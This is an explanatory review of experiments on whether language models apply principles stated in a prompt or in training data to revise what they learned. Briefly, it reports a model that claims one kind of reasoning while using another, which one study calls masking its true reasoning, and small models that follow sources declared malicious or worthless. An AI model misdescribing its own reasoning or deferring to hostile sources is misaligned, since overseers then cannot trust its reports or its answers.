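# Can a language model use a stated principle to reinterpret what it learned in training?

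## What it means to apply a principle to what is already learned

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets nearly all of its abilities from training on text such as encyclopedias, forum posts, novels and sales copy, errors included. People then try to correct the result with general statements. A user mentions in a question that a certain website is unreliable, or a company trains its model on a document that forbids deception. Each of these is a stated principle, meaning a general claim or rule, put into words, that implies verdicts on particular cases. Whether a stated principle can change how a model uses what it learned earlier, and how far the change spreads, depends partly on how the model stores what it learned.

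### Training and stored knowledge

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm runs the network over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes this as seeking the weights θ that maximise Σ log P(x; θ), a sum over all documents x. The formula has no term for truth, so if a false sentence appears often in the documents, a network that predicts it scores higher than one that does not.

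A model needs many facts to predict text well. For example, it will reliably rank "Florence" first after the words "Dante was born in" only if it has somehow registered Dante's birthplace. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of this form, which measure what a model can retrieve from its weights without outside help. From here on, "stored knowledge" means everything a model has absorbed into its weights in training, including habits and attitudes as well as facts. It does not include what is in the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used.

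Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web pages into an assistant that answers questions. It adjusts the same weights as pretraining, so what the model learns in fine-tuning builds on what it learned before.

### In-context and out-of-context reasoning

For a principle to affect stored knowledge, the model has to combine the two, either in writing or internally. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the difference by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that may write out its steps can write that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize. This is in-context reasoning, in which the premises are in the prompt or the model's own written steps. If the model has to answer immediately and still names Cela,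 it has presumably combined the two facts inside the forward pass, the single run of computation that turns a text into a prediction. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which the premises come only from training and the model never writes the reasoning out.

The word "presumably" is needed because the model might have seen that exact question in training and memorised the answer. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure, so they look for questions too unusual to have been memorised, and this one probably is. Some of the reasoning may also happen earlier, during training, as the network finds a compact way to fit many separate facts.

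Slides by Evans, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate the contrast with a simple logical inference. Given "A implies B" and "A" in one prompt, a model can derive B in writing. The same inference is much harder if the two premises appear in separate training documents and the model can't write out its steps. Applying a principle stated in the prompt is like the easier case, or at least halfway to it, because one premise is in the prompt and the model has to supply the other from its weights. If the principle was also learned in training, neither premise is in the prompt.

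### Factual and normative principles

"This almanac is unreliable" is a factual principle, about what is true or whom to believe. "Do not deceive" is a normative principle, about what ought to be done. A model that successfully applies the factual principle should become less confident in claims it learned from the almanac. Applying the normative one can change how the model acts without changing what it believes about the world. For example, a model trained on poker manuals and sales letters should still be able to explain how a bluff works, but it should not bluff the person it is talking to.

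Normative principles also have exceptions that their wording leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to David Ross, who wrote in 1930 of prima facie obligations. Such a duty gives good grounds for concluding that one ought to act, but further facts can defeat those grounds. For example, the duty not to deceive can give way when someone keeps quiet about a surprise party. A model that applied "do not deceive" with perfect consistency to every sentence it had learned, including those in novels, would therefore have misread the principle. Factual principles at least sometimes have a numerical target.

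### Four grades of success

Suppose a model learned in training that a town's lighthouse is older than its harbour, and its only source was an old almanac. It also learned, from other sources, that the harbour opened in 1850. Someone now gives the model the principle that the almanac is unreliable. Its response can range from merely professing agreement to thoroughly revising what it believes, and it is useful to distinguish four grades.

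| Grade | "The almanac is unreliable" | "Do not deceive" |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asked about the almanac, the model answers that it is unreliable | Asked for its rules, the model includes honesty |
| Override | Asked whether the lighthouse is older than the harbour, it no longer answers with a confident yes | Asked for a fake customer review, it declines |
| Propagation | Asked whether the town had a lighthouse in 1849, it is now unsure | Asked for a sales chart, it does not cut the axis to make growth look steeper |
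| Reinterpretation | In a new conversation, drafting a guide to the coast, it leaves out or flags other claims that came from the almanac | Summarising an old sales manual, it points out that the "last one in stock" trick is deceit, though nobody asked |

To check whether a model can use a principle to override stored knowledge, a tester picks a question on which the two lead to different answers, then asks it once with the principle and once without. A model that has only learned to recite gives the same answer both times.

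To test whether a principle has propagated, we can ask about a consequence that its wording does not mention. The 1849 question names neither the almanac nor the harbour, and a model that has changed only its answer to the original question will still treat the lighthouse as a fact. But a model can also fail because it cannot combine the facts involved. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models know two facts and still fail to combine them, even without a principle to apply. A fair test therefore first checks that the model could make the inference before the principle was introduced. It also counts inferences that do not follow from the principle, such as doubting every lighthouse on the coast. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that sound generalisation and false inference from newly trained facts come from the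 same mechanism, the association of concepts.

Beyond applying a principle widely, reinterpretation requires the model to re-evaluate material it had already learned, unprompted and across contexts. The tester therefore uses a different kind of task and a prompt that neither mentions the almanac nor hints that reliability is at issue. The claims under test must also be ones that nobody corrected individually. If the developer has trained the model on a list of the almanac's errors, a changed answer about a listed item is ordinary new learning, so only changed answers about items left off the list can show that the model applied the principle.

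### How much should change

The four grades measure how far a revision goes. They leave open how large it should be at any one point, and for the almanac that has an exact answer. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the odds on a claim after hearing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a factor:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

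Suppose the claim about the lighthouse starts at odds of 1:4, a probability of 20%. The almanac states the claim, and the almanac is trusted enough that this multiplies the odds by 36. The odds become 36:4, or 9:1, a probability of 90%.

A factor of 36 may look arbitrary, but it corresponds to a definite degree of trust. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, analyse a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is one of two things. Either it is perfectly reliable, or it is a randomizer that in effect flips a coin, equally likely to assert a claim whether the claim is true or false. A reader who gives the almanac a 35 in 37 chance of being the reliable sort, about 95%, expects it to assert a true claim with probability 35/37 + ½ × 2/37 = 36/37. For a false claim only the coin can produce the assertion, and the probability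 is 1/37. The ratio is 36. (In this model trust moves as well. An almanac that asserts something improbable loses some credit, and here the reader's confidence in it slips from about 95% to 87.5%.)

Then the reader learns that the almanac is a coin-flipper. Both probabilities are now ½, the factor is 1, and the odds return to 1:4. The odds on every other claim that the reader learned only from the almanac also return to their earlier values, including claims the reader has not thought about in years.

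It is easy to lower the odds too far. The claim started at 1:4 and should return there, because the discovery about the coin-flipping is no evidence that the lighthouse is the younger building. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. The discovery is an undercutting defeater, so it removes the almanac's entry as support for the claim without making it evidence against the claim. Odds below 1:4 would be justified only if the almanac systematically printed falsehoods. The factor would then be inverted to 1/36, and the odds would drop to 1:144.

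If a parish register, independent of the almanac, had also supported the claim by a factor of 4, the odds would have been 36:1, and discrediting the almanac would reduce them to even. A model that rejected every claim the almanac had printed would be wrong to reject this one, because the register still supports it.

This is a demanding standard, and philosophers have objections to treating it as the ideal of rational revision. It is still useful for judging models, and small models fail to meet it even in easy conditions. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that Qwen and Gemma models shifted toward a predictor's answer even though the prompt described the predictor as right no more often than chance.

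### Why a network may be unable to do it

Removing the almanac's factor from a belief requires knowing that the factor was applied. Odds of 9:1 can come from prior odds of 1:4 and a factor of 36, or from prior odds of 3:1 and a factor of 3. The two claims look equally secure, but if the almanac turns out to be unreliable, confidence should fall to 20% in the first and only to 75% in the second. Someone who had kept only the final odds could not tell which claim was which. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, makes a related point in defending Bayesian updating against a critic's charge that it leaves no room for defeaters that arrive late. Wagner answers that it does leave room, provided the updating runs over a suitable division of the possibilities. For the almanac, that means keeping "the almanac is reliable" as a separate question.

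Programs that record what supports each belief have existed since the 1970s. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979. It gives each belief a node, marks the node IN or OUT, and attaches a record of what justifies the belief. In the almanac example, it would list "the almanac asserts this" and "the almanac is reliable" as joint support for the lighthouse claim. If the second of these were switched to OUT, the program would follow its recorded links and retract every claim that had no other support. Claims supported by the parish register would stay IN. Doyle's system doesn't assign probabilities to beliefs, but it keeps the kind of record that the almanac case needs.

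Standard pretraining does not record which documents a model's knowledge came from. Each document shifts the weights a little, millions of others shift the same weights, and only the combined result remains. Khalifa and colleagues remark that standard pretraining neglects attribution and that models are "often oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge. Finding where in the training data a model picked up a given piece of knowledge is still an open research question, according to *NanoKnow* (2026). People are often in a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* notes that we forget the evidence for many of our beliefs and tend to keep them after learning that the original grounds were inadequate.

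Khalifa and colleagues tested how well a language model can retain the source of what it learns. They took a model with 1.1 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 short documents of facts about fictitious people, each document carrying an identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the document behind each answer, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier was repeated after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first citation was the correct document for 47.3% of those answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model could still answer the questions but cited poorly unless it first wrote out the rest of the document, which brought the source back into its context. In that case it had learned the facts but mostly not which document they came from.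 The experiment also shows that training can store this link when the data repeat it, though the model was small and the text artificial.

Training on ordinary text may slightly encourage a language model to record where claims came from. An almanac has a recognisable style, and a model predicts almanac pages better if it learns which claims tend to appear in that style. Some trace of the source could therefore survive in the weights, and experiments with labelled and discredited sources look for its effects. But a trace that helps predict the next line of an almanac is much less than a list of everything the model learned from the almanac, and the model would need something close to that list to apply a principle that discredits the almanac.

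## Principles stated in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a principle is to write it into the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned in training, and the principle has to override that knowledge whenever the two conflict. Researchers usually create this conflict deliberately by attaching a new rule to a familiar word, symbol or task, so that they know in advance what the model would answer from memory.

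### Flipped labels

Some early experiments conveyed the rule through examples, without stating it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt opened with 16 solved examples per class. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, until every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that follows the examples instead of what it learned in training will flip its answers too. The researchers scored answers against the original labels, so a low score means the model overrode its training. A model that scores 90% with normal examples would score 10% if it flipped every answer.

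The test covered five model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models hardly changed their answers even when every example contradicted them. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where 0% would mean it followed the flipped labels every time. (Wei and Zhou (2023), in a summary with the same title, attribute this fall to a related model, code-davinci-002.) The GPT-3 models dropped only to about 50%, the score for guessing, so the examples had apparently made them less likely to use the old labels without teaching them the new ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the old labels appears as models get larger. The PaLM models allow the cleanest comparison because they share their training data and differ only in size.

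Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at picking up an arbitrary mapping but worse at picking up one that contradicts the ordinary meaning of a word. The instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did better than PaLM when the examples used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". With all labels flipped, PaLM's score could fall as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's did not fall below chance at any size.

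Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% after eight correctly labelled film reviews and 47.4% after eight with flipped labels, which is close to guessing, as with GPT-3. Krishna Kumar also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate has to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one.

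Another difficulty with reading these results as failures is that Krishna Kumar's prompts still opened with an ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment of the review. A model that did not flip its answers was following the only rule stated in the prompt. These results therefore don't show what a model would do if the prompt stated the principle for flipping.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

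Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used prompts to change the background assumptions of eleven tasks while keeping the procedure the same. They call these assumptions the task's "world". Arithmetic normally assumes base ten, for example, and Python normally numbers the items of a list from 0. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned a general method of addition should get both right.

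A model might also fail because it did not understand the new rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check, a much easier question that still depends on the rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes right after a given one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 90% of these questions correctly but got only 23.4% of two-digit sums right in base nine, against 100% in base ten. In the card game SET, GPT-4 always found the card that completes a set under the normal rules, but did so only 21% of the time when the prompt inverted the rule for one attribute.

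GPT-4 did better when the new rule was more common. It scored 82.3% in base eight and 63.0% in base sixteen, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base eleven. It also did far worse in base nine than in base eight, even though nine is closer to ten. A rule in the prompt therefore seems to work partly by cueing a version of the task that the model has already been trained on.

The altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base eleven needs an extra digit, and people would also slow down in an unfamiliar base. Wu and colleagues partly accept this objection, but suppose that a person with enough time could solve the tasks. The stated rule alone did not bring out all of the model's ability. GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base nine when it reasoned step by step, and 88.4% after 16 worked examples.

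GPT-4 is now an old model, so its arithmetic results are weak evidence about current ones. But researchers have also studied when a stated rule prevails in other settings. *Untangle the KNOT* (2024) reports that when a passage contradicted their stored knowledge, models followed the passage if they could read the answer directly from it, but tended to fall back on stored knowledge if the question required complex reasoning. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite failure. When told to trust their own knowledge over a contradictory passage, few models did so more than 60% of the time on scientific and factual questions, though they did rather better on commonsense questions.

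### Operators with new meanings

Programming allows a stricter test because formal rules determine the right answer. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with a complete set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final value of every variable. One condition used the usual rules. Another swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracted and − added, < meant "greater than", and "and" was exchanged with "or". In a third, the operators kept their usual functions but were written as letters of the Caucasian Albanian script, which appears in hardly any training text.

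Models could do badly with exchanged operators because they cannot follow formal rules at all. The third condition tests for this, since its rare letters also force a model to consult the rules but have no stored meaning that could interfere. The researchers also checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules to descriptions in plain English. Most models scored near the maximum on this check in all three conditions.

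The table shows the percentage of programs whose final state each model predicted correctly. People wrote the programs, which were typically about 19 lines long. The rules were in a notation that describes a program's run one small step at a time.

| Model | Usual rules | Exchanged operators | Rare letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
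| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Every model in the table lost more from the exchanged operators than from the rare letters. DeepSeek-Qwen dropped by 92 points, although it could follow the same rules well enough when they used rare letters. Most likely, these models kept treating + as plus. Flan-PaLM showed the same pattern when it learned "foo" and "bar" easily but did not learn to use "negative" to mean positive.

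Gemini-2.5-pro's score hardly fell, so the failure is not inherent to language models. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69% under the usual rules and 39% with exchanged operators. When the researchers wrote the rules in a different, coarser notation, QwQ's score with exchanged operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%.

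### Words with new meanings

When a prompt redefines an ordinary word, models usually use the new meaning. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, had nine models translate Mandarin sentences into English, using prompts that redefined one noun. For example, the prompt might state that *mǎnóng*, "programmer", means "apple". The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations and the familiar one in 19%. Most of the remaining translations contained neither.

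The experiment varied several conditions separately, and most of them shifted the balance:

| Condition | Share of translations with the new meaning |
|---|---|
| Sentence suits the new meaning ("ripe") | 86% |
| Sentence suits the familiar meaning ("employed") | 64% |
| Redefined word is rare | 79% |
| Redefined word is common | 71% |
| Prompt gives a bare dictionary entry | 82% |
| Prompt presents the definition as part of a game | 72% |
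| Prompt has "may mean" in place of "means" | 57% |

A careful reader would do some of this too. A sentence about ripeness is evidence that the word refers to fruit, and a tentative definition deserves less weight than a firm one. The models also relied more on the other evidence when the definition was weaker. "May mean" lowered the use of the new meaning by 25 points in sentences that favoured the familiar meaning and by 11 points in sentences that favoured the new one.

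Factors unrelated to evidence also affected how often the models used the new meaning. Two copies of the definition, one at the start of the prompt and one after the sentence, raised the share to 87%, while two copies in the middle left it at 75%. Five copies in the middle lowered it slightly. Larger models used the new meaning more often than smaller ones of the same family, in line with the flipped-label results, whether or not the prompt called for it. When told to use what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, seven of the nine models still used the new meaning more than half the time. To follow that instruction, they had to infer that the definition in the next sentence was such a rule, but this is not a hard inference.

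Models usually adopt the new meaning of *mǎnóng* but keep the old meaning of +, probably in part because their stored association with + is stronger. Common words resisted redefinition more than rare ones, and a model that has read a great deal of code has seen few symbols as often as +. The number of times the model must apply the rule also matters. It must apply the new meaning once in a translation but at every redefined operator in a program, where a single lapse can make the result wrong. Suppose a model applies a new meaning three times out of four, about the average in the translation study, and its lapses are independent. It will complete ten redefined operations without a mistake about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Real lapses probably cluster, but the calculation shows how a model can follow a principle in most single uses and still fail almost every long task. This also fits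 the finding in *Untangle the KNOT* that models return to stored knowledge when the reasoning gets complex.

### Sources with a declared reliability

A claim about how far to trust a source is a factual principle with a correct numerical effect, unlike a redefinition, which is true by stipulation. Guo and colleagues, who found that small models gave weight to a predictor no better than chance, tested nine declared accuracies, r, from 0% to 100%. They gave the model four-option multiple-choice questions and told it that a predictor is correct with probability r, otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and picked, say, D on this question.

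If D is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability r. If D is wrong, the predictor has to err, which happens with probability 1 − r, and then has to land on D out of three wrong options, so it names D with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule the odds on D should therefore change by the factor

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should count against D, and if the predictor is never right, the hint rules D out.

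The researchers estimated each model's answer probabilities with and without the hint by sampling at least 200 answers per question in each condition. The next table compares the correct factor with the average change in two models, converted from the logarithms that Guo and colleagues report.

| Declared accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
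| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

Qwen treated a predictor with 95% accuracy almost exactly as it should, but it also multiplied the odds of the predictor's option by 15 when the predictor was guessing. Gemma multiplied them by roughly five almost regardless of the stated accuracy. When told that the predictor is never right, Qwen chose the predictor's option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, up from about 49% for each without a hint.

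The factors are correct only if the model treats the description of the predictor as true. A suspicious reader might doubt that description, because people seldom pass on predictions they know to be worthless. This doubt could justify a small rise in the odds, but hardly a fifteenfold one.

Both models lowered their odds on an option when the prompt contained a direct hint against it. When a professor in the prompt thought that the answer was *not* D, Qwen's odds on D fell by a factor of about 22 and Gemma's by about 4.5. The models failed to draw the same conclusion when told that a predictor that is never right chose D, even though this is stronger evidence against D. To use that evidence, a model has to derive the conclusion from a stated principle, whereas the professor's hint states it directly.

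Warnings had a weaker effect than they should. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of about 1.5, compared with at least sevenfold for a hint from the user's dog. Guo and colleagues propose that training which rewards agreement could teach a model to follow bad sources. They trained a tiny network on artificial questions, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains the behavior of Qwen and Gemma. The Qwen and Gemma models are also very small, and larger ones may discount a bad source better.

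This test is easier than the almanac example in one respect. The doubtful claim appears in the prompt next to the statement of its source's reliability, so the model doesn't have to remember where the claim came from.

### What written-out reasoning adds

A model that writes out its steps can apply the principle at each one, but this does not always help it favour the principle over habit. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score in the altered card game from 21% to 61% but lowered the score in base eight from 82.3% to 60.2%. The programming experiment suggests a more specific limit. Without written steps, Llama-3.3 70B correctly predicted 25% of final states under the usual rules, 12% with the rare letters and 5% with exchanged operators. With written steps, it predicted 77%, 48% and 2% respectively. Reasoning helped it a great deal to follow rules, except where the rules contradicted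 what it knew, possibly because it kept reading + as plus at every step.

The translation study found that reasoning can also have opposite effects on different models. Wu, Court and Elsner reran their prompts with reasoning switched on for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When told to ignore the new rule, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 29% of translations without reasoning and 0% with it. Its use of the new meaning in the other prompts stayed above 99%. Across all prompts, reasoning raised use of the new meaning from 57% to 99% in the smaller Qwen3 model and from 88% to nearly 100% in the larger one, so both used it almost every time even when told to ignore the new rule.

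Reasoning seems to strengthen the influence of whichever part of the prompt the model starts from. GPT-5.5 apparently started from the instruction about the definition, and the Qwen3 models from the definition itself. This is a guess about the cause, and the comparison is imperfect because the companies implement reasoning differently and the models had different length limits. The hint study also fits this explanation, since Qwen and Gemma wrote out their reasoning before every answer. In one case, Qwen 3.5 concluded, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

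### Following a rule and revising a view

If a model adds flawlessly in base nine when the prompt asks for it, nobody would infer that it has revised what it learned about 35 + 46, and it would be a defect if it had. The same is true of *mǎnóng* and exchanged operators. Success in these experiments shows only that the model can override what it learned, because the principle is a stipulation and leaves no belief about the world to revise. GPT-5.5 with reasoning almost always used the new meanings when the prompt called for them, and never did when instructed to ignore them. This is good instruction-following, and it is possible only because the model retained the familiar meanings.

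A model can adopt the vocabulary of a principle without applying it. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told eight models which kind of reasoning to use on logic problems, often a kind that did not suit the problem. Another model then judged which kind each answer had used. In 43.5% of all answers the models ignored the instruction and reasoned in the way that suited the task, and in 18.6% they followed an unsuitable instruction. In one case, the prompt told Llama-3.3 70B to use abduction, the search for the most plausible explanation, to decide whether Missoula is in Montana. The model wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then took the fact directly from a premise that listed Montana's cities, which is deduction. Tan and colleagues describe this as the model choosing to mask its true reasoning, though an answer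 that echoes the prompt doesn't establish any such intention.

The same study trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found it much easier to detect which kind of reasoning the prompt had asked for than to predict whether the model would comply. Evidently, a model can represent an instruction internally without following it.

Correct verdicts can be just as misleading, because a model might reach them without using the principle. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tests this for normative rules by having five models judge whether cases across 20 domains complied with a regulation in the prompt. When the researchers deleted the regulation, swapped it for another or negated it, many of the correct verdicts hardly changed. The models had presumably relied on a general sense of what regulations forbid. But where the rule settled the outcome, the score for sensitivity to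 a swapped rule rose to between 0.73 and 1.00, which shows that the models could use the rule when they had to.

The same lesson applies to moral theories. Suppose someone tells a model to judge cases by utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. If the model then condemns a pointless theft, this is no evidence that it used the theory, since such a theft is wrong on nearly every moral view. A useful test case is one where the theory's verdict differs from the model's usual one, such as breaking a deathbed promise that nobody else knows about in order to do more good. The tester would then remove the theory, or replace it with one that makes promises binding, and see whether the model's verdict changes. If it does, the model has applied the theory to that case. This doesn't show that the model has come to accept the theory, because a model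 can work out what a utilitarian would conclude without being one.

A principle stated in a prompt also affects only the conversations that include it. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so a model that doubted the almanac yesterday will trust it again today unless someone repeats the warning. A developer can repeat it automatically by placing the principle at the start of every conversation. The model still has to apply the principle to the same stored knowledge each time, though from outside this may look like a lasting change of view. A model can also abandon prompted beliefs when a user challenges them, although developers can train it to believe the facts in its prompt.

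## Principles stated in the training data

A developer can also put a principle into the training data, so that it shapes the weights and no prompt has to repeat it. The principle then appears as a declarative statement, a sentence about how things are or should be. Most training text consists of demonstrations, which show a behaviour without stating the rule behind it, and these can conflict with the declarative statements. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to write a BBC weather report for London in 2050. If the model copies the statistics of the BBC reports in its training text, it will produce the temperatures of 2023. But its training text also included scientific papers that predict warming. If the 2050 report comes out warmer, a general claim in the papers has changed what the model writes in a weather report.

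A principle stated in the training data can lead a model to reinterpret what it learned only if such statements can affect its behaviour, and can still do so when training examples point the other way. Researchers tested both conditions in 2023, on models that are now old.

### From a description to a behaviour

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers in German, and another replies with a country's international calling code. The training data described these behaviours but contained no examples of them. The researchers then asked how Pangolin would answer an English question such as "What's the weather like today?" and counted a German reply as a success. The prompt did not mention German and the model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first, so the rule could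 only come from its weights.

This failed at first. The researchers trained the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description, and it got at most 6% of answers right across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training. They attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. They also added demonstrations of three other chatbots, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These raised the score further, but only if the data also contained paraphrases.

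Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrasing helps. One likely reason is that a model can predict a repeated sentence perfectly by memorising its wording, but hundreds of paraphrases are easier to predict if it stores what they have in common. If so, a developer who repeats a principle verbatim in the training data may teach the model only to recite it. Even the smallest models in the study learned to recall the descriptions, but larger models were better at following them. When the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, so that the model had to combine two training documents, the best average score was 9%.

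The same paper contains a test that resembles the almanac example. The training data gave two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one attributed to "TechNews" and one to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, it also contained an unattributed description that matched one of the two. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20. When TechNews had been right about 75% of the first 40, the model gave the TechNews description 92% of the time. When the two sources had been equally reliable, it did so 60% of the time. The model had learned which source to favour and extended this to claims that nothing in the data confirmed. But no document stated that TechNews was reliable, so the model had to learn this from how often its descriptions matched the unattributed ones. The test also required the model only to recall a description, and early attempts to make models act on the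 more reliable one were inconclusive.

A description can also help a model find a rewarded behaviour in later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model, LLaMA-7B, with up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German, without mentioning German in the prompt. After 500 steps, a model that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A control model, trained on the same data without Pangolin, never learned to earn the bonus. Afterwards the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the description no longer limited when the behaviour occurred.

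### Statements against examples

No training example showed Pangolin answering in English, so little in the training data conflicted with the description. Meinke and Evans set up a direct conflict between examples and statements. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refuses every question about a body part and answers every question about a household object. The conversations left out some body parts, such as the hip. For these, they added 200 paraphrases of a statement that chatbots should answer questions about them (for half the parts) or refuse to (for the other half). For a question about a sore hip, the examples could therefore favour refusing while the statement favoured answering.

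Refusals in the training data began with "Sorry" and answers with "Sure", so the researchers compared the odds of these two words in a model M, trained on conversations and statements, with the odds in a model D, trained on the conversations alone:

effect = s × [ log( P_M(Sure) / P_M(Sorry) ) − log( P_D(Sure) / P_D(Sorry) ) ]

Here s is +1 if the statement favours answering and −1 if it favours refusing, so a positive effect means that the model moved in the stated direction. The average effect over 20 training runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Since the logarithm is natural, this multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise in the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, although the same effect would raise a probability of exactly 1% to just under 2%. At any of these probabilities, the model still refused nearly every time.

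A second experiment tested scale. The demonstrations were 300 short profiles of teachers, in which, for example, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. For each country the profiles left out, the researchers added statements that contradicted or supported the pattern. For example, they stated that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. A model that followed the European pattern would make 20% of Italian teachers women, while one that followed the statements would make about 90% of them women. Moving from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds that an Italian teacher is a woman by 36, from 1:4 to 9:1.

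The table gives the factors that the models reached, converted from the logarithms Meinke and Evans report. All but a few of the smallest effects in their experiments were statistically significant.

| Condition | GPT-3, 0.4B weights | GPT-3, 175B | Llama-2, 7B | Llama-2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and prompt name the country | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
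| Statements name only large cities, prompt names the country | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Statements use "men" and "women", profiles "Male" and "Female" | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The lower three rows are controls for word matching. A model that had often seen "Italy" near "female" might write "Female" after "Italy" whatever the statements meant. The researchers had already guarded against this by phrasing about half of the statements negatively, as in "There are scarcely any male teachers". In the controls, the crucial words no longer appeared together, yet most of the effect sizes stayed above 1. In another check, on Llama-2 7B, each profile opened with the teacher's name, so the model had to choose a woman's name before any word for gender appeared, and the factor was still 2.4. Word matching alone can't explain these results. But the effect shrank as the inference got longer. In Llama-2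 7B, it fell from 4.3 to 1.4 when the prompt named Rome instead of Italy.

Scale made surprisingly little difference. The factor rose from 1.4 in the smallest GPT-3 model to 1.7 in the largest, which was more than 400 times larger, with a dip in between. This trend is much weaker than the one for principles in the prompt. Including statements about other countries that matched the profiles also helped little. A reader who found these statements accurate would trust the ones about Italy much more, but in the largest GPT-3 the factor rose only from 1.7 to 1.9.

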